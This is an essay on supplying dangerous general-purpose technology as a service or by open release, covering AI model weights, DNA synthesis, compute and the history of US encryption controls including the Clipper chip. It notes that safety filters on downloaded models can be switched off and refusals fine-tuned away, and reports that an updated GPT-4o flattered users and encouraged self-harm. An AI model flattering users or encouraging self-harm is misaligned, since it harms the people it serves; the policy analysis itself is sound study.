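# Central Provision and Open Distribution of Dangerous General-Purpose Technology

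## What central provision and open distribution mean

Some technologies can be used for almost any purpose, good or bad. Encryption can hide bank transfers from thieves and drug deals from the police. A machine that assembles DNA can make an ingredient for a vaccine or a piece of a dangerous virus. The maker of such a technology can supply it in two ways. Under central provision, a provider keeps the technology and offers it as a service, so the provider can screen users, log their activity, update the technology and refuse requests. Under open distribution, users receive the technology itself and can run, copy and change it without the maker's involvement. People have argued over this choice since the 1970s, first about cryptography and lately mainly about artificial intelligence.

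Sometimes a maker uses both central provision and open distribution for the same technology. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released V4-Pro, a language model that writes text and code. Developers could send requests to the model on DeepSeek's servers through a programming interface (an API), and anyone could download the same model. According to DeepSeek's model card, terms of service govern the API, while the download comes under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people use, copy, alter and sell the material.

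An API customer opens an account, sends text and gets text back, but never receives a copy of the model. A downloader gets a folder of files. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, has dozens of these files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes, and gives the few commands needed to start the model on one's own server. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put their total size at 865 gigabytes.

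An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The software that runs them is small and fairly generic, so anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights.

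"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights withhold their training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing data makes a model harder to rebuild but does not stop anyone from running, copying or changing it.

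### What the provider can do, and what the user gains

DeepSeek's contracts illustrate how a provider can control the use of its service. Its terms of use require users to register with accurate information and allow it to refuse them functions if it suspects the information is false (DeepSeek, 2026). This is a mild know-your-customer check (checking who a customer is before serving them), and an email address is weak evidence of identity. The company may also review users' behaviour by technical means and filter for risky content. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a policy under which the service may collect prompts, uploaded files and chat history. If DeepSeek suspects a crime, it keeps the records and reports to the authorities.

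The provider can also change the service or end it. The right of use is revocable, and DeepSeek's API terms (2025) allow the company to close accounts and prohibit re-registration without notice. The terms also forbid users from trying to discover the models behind the service, even though DeepSeek gives its models away elsewhere.

A contract only establishes that a provider may do these things. Whether it does them, and how well, outsiders can rarely see.

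None of these controls works once a user has downloaded the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Trained refusal of harmful requests is part of the weights themselves, but users can still weaken it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose.

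The same lack of control is what makes holding the model attractive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, list what users get from running a model on their own hardware:

- Privacy: sensitive text never leaves the building.
- Modification: users can fine-tune without restriction, for instance for a language that no large company serves.
- Continuity: the version that worked yesterday is there tomorrow.
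- Independence: no outside firm has to stay in business, or stay friendly.

Continuity matters when a provider retires a model. When DeepSeek launched V4, it told API customers that two older model names would stop working on 24 July 2026, and that requests under those names were already going to one of the new models. Anyone with an older model on disk could keep using it. A local copy also makes users independent of the provider's service and of the network. DeepSeek's API terms do not guarantee availability in any particular jurisdiction. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, using a model small enough to run on a phone.

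V4-Pro is free to download but expensive to run. It occupies 865 gigabytes, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about a fifth more memory than the model itself occupies. V4-Pro therefore needs roughly 1,040 gigabytes of memory, or eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips. At early 2025 prices of about $32,000 each, the chips cost about a quarter of a million dollars, excluding servers and electricity. Many users will rent chips instead, which means they will again have a provider, though a different one.

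### Why only one of the arrangements is reversible

A file is easy to copy, and deleting the original does not delete the copies. Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person will still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

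Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had no way to recall those copies, even if someone found a problem with the model.

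Distribution is easier to reverse for physical things. Nobody can duplicate a DNA synthesiser overnight, and the machine needs a steady supply of chemicals. Chips wear out, and police can seize them. A company that sells such equipment still gives up most of the control it would have kept by running a service, but not permanently or to everyone.

A provider, a government or a thief can end central provision. The provider can withdraw the service, as happened with GPT-4o. A government can order it to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models for all customers after a US order to keep them from foreign nationals, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A thief can copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could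 withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Theft differs from the other two because it cannot be reversed once the thief posts the weights. A provider or government that switches a model off can switch it on again, but a model with posted weights is openly distributed for good, without any of the testing that a responsible developer would do before a release. A provider that keeps its model secure can still decide to distribute it later, a decision it could not take back. Only the provider has that choice, however, and it makes users' access less secure.

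### The range between the poles

Structured access means deliberately using a provider's controls to keep a capability available while limiting what people do with it. The term comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). AI researchers had been debating which code and models to publish, and had treated this only as a question of how much information to share. Shevlane argued that software is also a tool, and that people can use it remotely without receiving the means to reproduce it.

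Shevlane distinguished use controls, which limit who may do what with the system, from modification controls, which stop users from altering or reverse-engineering the system to get around the use controls. A provider needs both, because a rule against some use does little if the user can remove it. This is why he favoured serving AI from the cloud over shipping it to run on users' machines. He also considered the objection that structured access leaves a great deal of power with the developer.

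Bengio and colleagues sort AI releases into seven steps:

| Step | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website |
| API access | Build the model into their own software |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, within the licence |
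| Fully open | All of this, with no restrictions on use |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the important boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable, because release is irreversible from then on. Several arrangements make this boundary less sharp or delay crossing it.

A vetted-user programme is central provision limited to a small group of approved users. Anthropic opened its Fable 5 model to everyone in June 2026 but limited Mythos 5 to partners in a programme called Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fewer people can use a model provided this way, but the provider knows much more about each of them.

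Staged release means giving progressively larger groups access to a model, sometimes ending with a public download of the weights, as with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Casper and colleagues see the early stages as a chance to notice unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and withhold the weights if the model cannot meet them. Staging gives the developer more time, but once the weights are public, it has no more control than if it had skipped the stages.

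Companies can also host open-weight models. The chip maker NVIDIA runs V4-Pro on its own machines and offers it under its own service terms, according to its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page. Such a host can log, filter and ban much as a closed provider can, but a customer it bans can go to another host or download the weights.

In the last arrangement, the user owns the device, but it has to contact the maker for permission to work. Shevlane discusses licence keys and trusted hardware (chips that can hide a program's workings even from the machine's owner) as ways to keep some control over software on other people's computers. He also applies the idea to biology, where a company could print DNA as a service or build locks into the machines it sells. How much control the maker keeps depends on how hard the lock is to break, and on what happens if the maker goes bankrupt or the connection fails.

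### The four cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The secrecy that protects dissidents and companies is also the danger, because it protects criminals and hostile states too. In the centralised form, called key escrow, a third party stores copies of the keys so that authorities can read messages. In the distributed form, software makes the keys on the user's own device and gives nobody a copy. Cryptography is only loosely comparable to the other cases, because an escrow agent has power through the keys it stores and does not supply encryption message by message.

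Gene synthesis turns a sequence of letters in a computer file into physical DNA. People fear that someone will use it to make the genes of a dangerous virus or toxin. The central providers are synthesis companies, which make DNA to order and post it to the customer. They can check who the customer is and do sequence screening, which means comparing the ordered DNA with a list of dangerous sequences before making it. The distributed form is a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

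Computing power is less directly dangerous. Attackers need machines to guess passwords and run fraudulent websites, and can use them to run AI models with the safeguards removed. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft provide computing power centrally by renting out chips by the hour. They know who pays and can cut a customer off. Computing power is distributed when users own the chips themselves.

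The worry with AI models is that they will help people carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons and commit fraud, among other things. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the central providers, serving closed models to users. Open-weight models are the openly distributed form. This case overlaps with the previous one because anyone who runs downloaded weights on rented chips is still a cloud company's customer.

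### Three yardsticks

The first point of comparison is misuse, meaning harm that people do with the technology on purpose. The comparison should measure how much more harm people would do under one arrangement than under the other, given the tools they already have. For a release, researchers call this marginal risk. Good evidence would include an experiment measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the tool than with what they had before. It would also include an investigation that establishes which tool an attacker used and whether another would have worked, or a record of what people did after a provider turned them away. A count of banned accounts is weaker evidence because it rises when the provider looks harder as well as when abuse grows. Nobody monitors downloaded models centrally, so they have no matching count, and a naive tally will make closed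 models look worse.

Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies can decide who may use a capability, and for what. Signs of it include having few independent suppliers, how hard it is for users to switch between them, and cases where a company or government cut off lawful users, especially if those users had nowhere to appeal. Even when firms release their current model under a permissive licence, they keep a good deal of power if only a handful of them can afford to train the next one.

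Resilience is how well a society keeps working when a capability is misused, withdrawn or fails. Bengio and colleagues break it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Evidence of resilience would include the length of outages, the substitutes available to users, and how quickly defenders repaired a flaw after learning of it. It also matters whether defenders had an adaptation window, meaning time to prepare before a capability is available without safeguards. The same event can score differently on each measure. A provider that shuts down a service criminals are abusing may stop an attack but also leave a hospital without software it relies on.

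## Theory: when central control reduces harm

The case for central provision starts from the provider's ability to refuse dangerous people access to a capability, which should reduce the harm they do with it. But defenders also need to use the capability, or at least understand it, and a provider that keeps attackers out may hold defenders back. Whether central control reduces harm therefore depends on which side gains more from access, and on how much of that access each side could get elsewhere.

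### Who gains more from publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish the details. The critics said that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that holding it back was pointless.

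Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments carry over to AI. Publication helps only those attackers who are able to use a discovery but unable to make it themselves, a group they describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea mostly helps people who are nearly experts, code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

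Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication or if it leads more people to look for a fix. But a fix has to exist, and someone has to be able to distribute it cheaply.

There is a good case for publishing software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' machines install it over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. Publishing can be much more harmful in biology, where a paper on how to make a virus may help an attacker at once, while a vaccine may take years or never arrive (there is still none for HIV). Flaws in physical things are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's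 master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks more than the software. AI automates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already cloned a chief executive's voice to trick his company over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. The makers of Grover, a fake-news generator built to study the threat, filtered its articles through their own detector and found that those it missed were harder to catch, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls.

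They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. That seems right for fake text and voices, which were the main worry in 2020. It is less clear for an AI model that finds software flaws, because defenders can make the best use of this kind of knowledge, provided somebody installs the patches. The same model may well be able to produce fakes and find flaws, and only a provider can try to allow one use and refuse the other.

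### When both sides invest more

AI can make both attack and defence easier. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

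To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and defenders patch every flaw they find. On average, attackers then know of 100p(1 − p) unpatched flaws. That is 9 if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%.

A tool that makes software flaws easy for anyone to find could be harmful for a while and beneficial later. This supports giving defenders access first, since they could find most of the flaws before attackers begin looking. It is much weaker support for keeping the tool from the public permanently. The later benefit also depends on patches reaching every user and on no new flaws being added, but programmers add new ones all the time.

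### The vulnerable world

Some dangers may have no patch. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, but students would work out how to do it. It could ban glass, but shards would be lying around for decades. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to blow up a city, but among billions of people, that would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

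Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no body can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

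If a technology like this exists and there is no affordable defence against it, open distribution would be a disaster. Central provision is one of the milder remedies Bostrom considers. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Even if it is true, ordinary central provision might achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to cause such destruction. On the same assumption, a provider that turned away 90% of them would remove about a sixth to a third of the risk.

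This is why Bostrom considers watching everybody. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately sets aside the downsides, so the paper cannot settle whether such surveillance would be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Whoever ran the system would have enormous power over everyone else. Bostrom also describes a different kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to strike first. Restricting a technology to a few powerful holders does not reduce that danger and could increase it.

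Central control may also be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. They were somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Synthesis machines and large clusters of chips are somewhat similar bottlenecks, but copied model weights are not.

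Bostrom had considered the concentration of power more directly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which dealt more with the prompt publication of code and research ideas than with trained weights. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because more people could use the work at little cost. In the long run, he expected it to narrow the gap between competing developers. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make a very advanced system safe. If its rivals are close behind, it would lose its lead by pausing, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to skip the safety work.

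Close competition also makes it harder for a small group to capture the benefits of AI, and preventing such capture was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for existing. But openness may not spread power as widely as its supporters hope. Bostrom observes that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours people and states that are already rich. His argument for secrecy is also incomplete, because a lead gives a developer the chance to pause but doesn't ensure that the developer will.

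### Marginal risk and small increments

Most disputes about open-weight models concern harms less severe than the end of civilisation, and opposing sides often assume different baselines. For example, a language model can explain how a dangerous virus spreads, but Wikipedia can too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with closed models or older tools such as web search.

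Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They said these studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

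They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for AI that finds software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and a provider would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security tester's. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. Image-editing software had made such pictures possible for years, and a Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000. But users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person, and once somebody had shared the resulting model, it took little skill to use. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

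The judgement about software flaws is from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited AI companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Those findings do not establish what open weights added, but they mean the analysis needs redoing. The method is still useful because anyone using it has to say which step has changed.

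However, judging each release by its marginal risk can let small increases accumulate into a large one. If each new model raises the existing risk by 5%, no single developer adds much, but after twenty releases the risk is about 2.65 times what it was. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem in 2020. They thought researchers should disregard the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what others have published or soon will, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

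I think both sides have a point here, but they are answering different questions.

A single developer that holds back while everyone else publishes gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. A rule for the whole field could prevent much more, but somebody would have to enforce it, including on developers in other countries. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Beyond the Binary* warns that the lack of any catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe.

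### Using the lag

Even a field-wide rule would be hard to maintain indefinitely, because AI capabilities get cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies able to afford them. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, a government has to watch more and more people as the cost of that ability falls. She compares the second task to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces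 in ordinary soil.

Toner instead proposes treating the lag between closed and open models as an adaptation window, which she calls a "buffer". Once a closed model shows what attackers will soon be able to do, defenders can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, and help power and water companies improve their security. Developers can lengthen the window by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

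Much of this work requires no control over any model. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate these with a company facing AI-written phishing emails. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to spot the emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

The window helps only if people use it to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. Toner admits that the window may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Early access also gives the provider power over which defenders get to prepare.

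### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Attackers make a = 10 attempts a month, and a central service stops a share s = 90% of them. Under open distribution nothing stops an attempt, but it succeeds only if the target is still vulnerable. The vulnerable share starts at 100% and falls as e^(−t/T), where t is the time in months and T is the number of months defenders take to reduce the share to about 37%.

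Adding up the successful attacks over all future months gives:

- Open from the start: aT
- Central for ever: (1 − s)aT
- Central for L months, then open: (1 − s)aT(1 − e^(−L/T)) + aTe^(−L/T)

| Arrangement | Slow defence (T = 12) | Fast defence (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Open from the start | 120 | 30 |
| Central for 6 months, then open | about 77.5 | about 6.7 |
| Central for ever | 12 | 3 |

The six-month delay prevents about 35% of successful attacks when defence is slow and 78% when it is fast, so faster defence makes the delay more effective. If defence is extremely slow, say T = 120 because there is no vaccine, the same delay prevents only about 4%, and control would have to last much longer to prevent a large share of attacks.

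The model so far assumes that openness has no effect on defence. If immediate release instead attracts enough outside researchers to cut T from 12 months to below about 7.75, it does better than the six-month delay. This comparison is biased towards openness because it assumes that defenders in the delayed case never speed up, even after the release. If release speeds up defenders in both cases, immediate release does better only if it brings T below 1.2 months.

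Providers can also fail to prevent theft. If T = 12 again and there is a 1% chance each month that a thief steals the technology and posts it online, successful attacks under permanent central provision roughly double, from 12 to about 24. Theft alone cannot make central provision worse than immediate release in this model, because a leak at worst makes the technology as available as a release would have.

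Abuse by the provider, or a government order that cuts off lawful users, is different because it does harm of its own. Let D be that harm, measured in successful attacks, and let the monthly chance again be 1%, with no theft this time. The chance of at least one such failure is about 5.9% over six months and 45% over five years, by which time fewer than 1% of targets are still vulnerable. Counting one failure at most, and stopping the count after five years, the expected totals are:

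| Harm from provider failure (D) | Open from the start | Central for 6 months, then open | Central for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 83 | 57 |
| 400 | 120 | 101 | 193 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 136 | 465 |

Long-term central provision does best if D is below about 166, immediate release does best if D is above about 726, and the temporary delay does best in between. The calculation assumes that the provider's power ends when it releases the technology. If the same company will control the next model, this assumption makes the delay look better than it is.

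Evidence can narrow down several of these quantities. Researchers can estimate s by trying to get past safeguards or by placing test orders with DNA suppliers, and L by giving open and closed models the same tests. Records of how quickly people repaired known flaws give a rough idea of T. Leaks, court orders and shutdowns provide some evidence about the chance of provider failure, though the cases are few and varied. D is the hardest to estimate, because people have to decide how many frauds are as bad as one government silencing its critics.

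The model holds the number of attempts constant, although open distribution may attract new attackers and a banned user may switch to another provider. It overstates marginal risk because it includes attacks that would have succeeded with older tools. It also weights every successful attack equally, although one that caused a pandemic could do more harm than all the others combined. Finally, it leaves out new vulnerabilities and the ordinary benefits of using the technology.

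The worked example also leaves out harm from the provider's own use of the technology, so a model that never leaves the company appears harmless. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some of the most serious future risks may come from AI companies using models internally, which rules about deployment do not address.

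## The historical record: cryptography from 1976 to 2000

Cryptography is the only one of the four cases in which a government tried to keep central control but failed, and the technology spread everywhere. Between 1976 and 2000, the United States set the national encryption standard, required export licenses for encryption as it did for weapons, and tried to sell the public an encryption chip whose keys it kept. By 2000 it had given up most of this, despite the FBI's warning that criminals would become impossible to wiretap.

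### Keys and the first standard

Until the 1970s, every practical cipher was symmetric, meaning that it used the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. If a cipher has no flaw, an attacker can only try one key after another, so its strength depends on the number of possible keys. Each extra bit in the key doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

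Governments did most of their work on ciphers in secret, but banks came to need encryption for wire transfers. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher from IBM, and published how it worked. IBM had originally planned a 128-bit key, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted 48 bits. They compromised on 56. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a machine costing about $20 million could find a DES key in roughly a day. An intelligence agency could afford such a machine, though few criminals could.

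In 1976, Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption. With a symmetric cipher, two strangers must first share a key secretly, and the obvious way is through a central office they both trust. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. Strangers can then exchange secrets without a central office that a government could regulate.

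### Encryption as a munition

The government could still regulate trade. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls that US law treated encryption as a munition, like rocket launchers. Americans could make and use any encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and offering free encryption software for download counted as exporting.

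In 1992 the State Department agreed with the software industry to ease export licences for two ciphers, as long as the key had no more than 40 bits, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser. The American version used 128-bit keys, while the international version kept only 40 of those bits secret, few enough for a single personal computer to break the encryption in days. The American version was so much trouble to get that most people in the United States used the international one too, so a rule meant to keep foreigners' messages readable also left American shoppers with weak encryption.

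One person could also write strong encryption software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. PGP encrypts each message with a new symmetric key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Copies soon spread over the internet to other countries, and by 1996 nobody could have recovered them. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

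The export rules did not stop people from sending printed books abroad. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP's source code and built a new version of the program from them.

### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not restrict encryption inside the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that attached to an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would buy it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes three options that the Clinton administration considered. The administration could do nothing and risk losing its wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave businesses exposed, or, as it chose to do, promote strong encryption with a way in for the police.

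The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary programme. The chip was meant to work like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and its own secret device key. The government splits the device key into two parts and stores one in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury. Police need both parts.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agree on a temporary session key. The chips use it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys.
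3. The chip also sends a "law enforcement access field". This contains the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip has encrypted with its device key. The chip then encrypts the whole field with a key that is the same in all Clipper chips and that the police have.
4. Police tapping the call open the access field and read the serial number. They take the number and their court order to the two departments, collect both parts of the device key and combine them.
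5. The device key unlocks the session key, and the session key unlocks both sides of the conversation.

The cipher would have been hard to break without the keys, since there are about 17 million times as many 80-bit keys as 56-bit ones. But users' privacy would also have depended on two government departments guarding a growing collection of keys and releasing them only for lawful wiretaps.

AT&T agreed to use Clipper in its telephone device and recalled the DES model. In return, the government promised to buy the new model in large numbers. In a directive from *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), the President told the Attorney General to pay for the devices with assets forfeited to the Justice Department. When the government invited comments on Clipper as a federal standard, it received 300 letters against and two in favour, according to a description of *Privacy on the Line* on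 the readers' site Skoob. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

A few months later, Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the access field. That June, The New York Times reported that the flaw let two people hold a conversation the police could not unscramble, though it did not help outsiders listen in. A criminal could therefore have used the NSA's cipher without the escrow. The federal standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that Clipper had met its basic design objective and was still the only technology of its kind.

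Hardly anyone outside the government bought the Clipper chip. The National Research Council reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, and that only some models contained the chip. The FBI alone had bought about 9,000, at roughly $1,000 each. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's note to the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

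Blaze thinks that Clipper would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software could already encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required customers to pay extra for a special chip that added only a way for the government to listen. Blaze was a sceptic from the start, but the sales figures support his view.

Criminals could also avoid a voluntary scheme by choosing something else. Documents that the campaign group EPIC obtained under freedom of information law show that the FBI believed this kind of encryption had to be mandatory. In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate panel that every encryption product sold in the country should give the police access (McCullagh, 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*). Congress never passed such a law.

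In his *Encryption Statement* (1997) to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Freeh accepted that some criminals would always find other products, but he argued that the police would keep much of their access if ordinary products came with stored keys. This argument was stronger than his critics often allowed, because criminals had gone on using ordinary telephones for decades even though they knew the police could tap them.

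### How the controls ended

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed a sixteen-member committee to study cryptography policy. Thirteen members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate the subject sensibly without it. This mattered because participants in the debate had often appealed to secrets they could not reveal.

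In its summary, published by the National Academies Press, the committee recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States and that products using DES should be easy to export. It thought the government should try escrow on its own communications before promoting it aggressively to everyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced.

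The committee wanted to relax export controls gradually, partly to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. Toner makes much the same argument for an adaptation window in AI. The committee also suggested encrypting the radio link between a mobile phone and the network. Police could still tap the call at the telephone company, and customers who felt reasonably secure would have less reason to buy a device that nobody could tap.

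Meanwhile, the export controls were being challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish it, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges held that the licensing rules restrained it unconstitutionally. The appeal court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. The suit had put the government under pressure, but it ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the government could ever require a licence to publish code.

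DES was also cheap to break. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced a machine built in under a year for less than $250,000. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that such an attack would cost $20 million, about 80 times as much. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, as trying every key would have taken about nine and a half days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12.5 seconds. In the follow-up contest, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

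The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the President moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department in late 1996 and eased controls on products with key recovery, a later name for escrow. In 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, and it let people post encryption source code online if they notified the Commerce Department. Restrictions on exports to a few hostile countries remained.

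It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were complaining about lost sales, the government was in danger of losing in court, and EFF had shown that the permitted ciphers were weak.

### What officials predicted, and what the wiretap reports show

In March 1995 Freeh told a House committee that criminals' telephone calls would become indecipherable unless the country resolved the encryption issue soon, according to a slide kept by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Two years later he told the Senate that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". His evidence was fairly modest. Encryption had frustrated the FBI's court-authorised surveillance 5 times in 1995 and 12 times in 1996.

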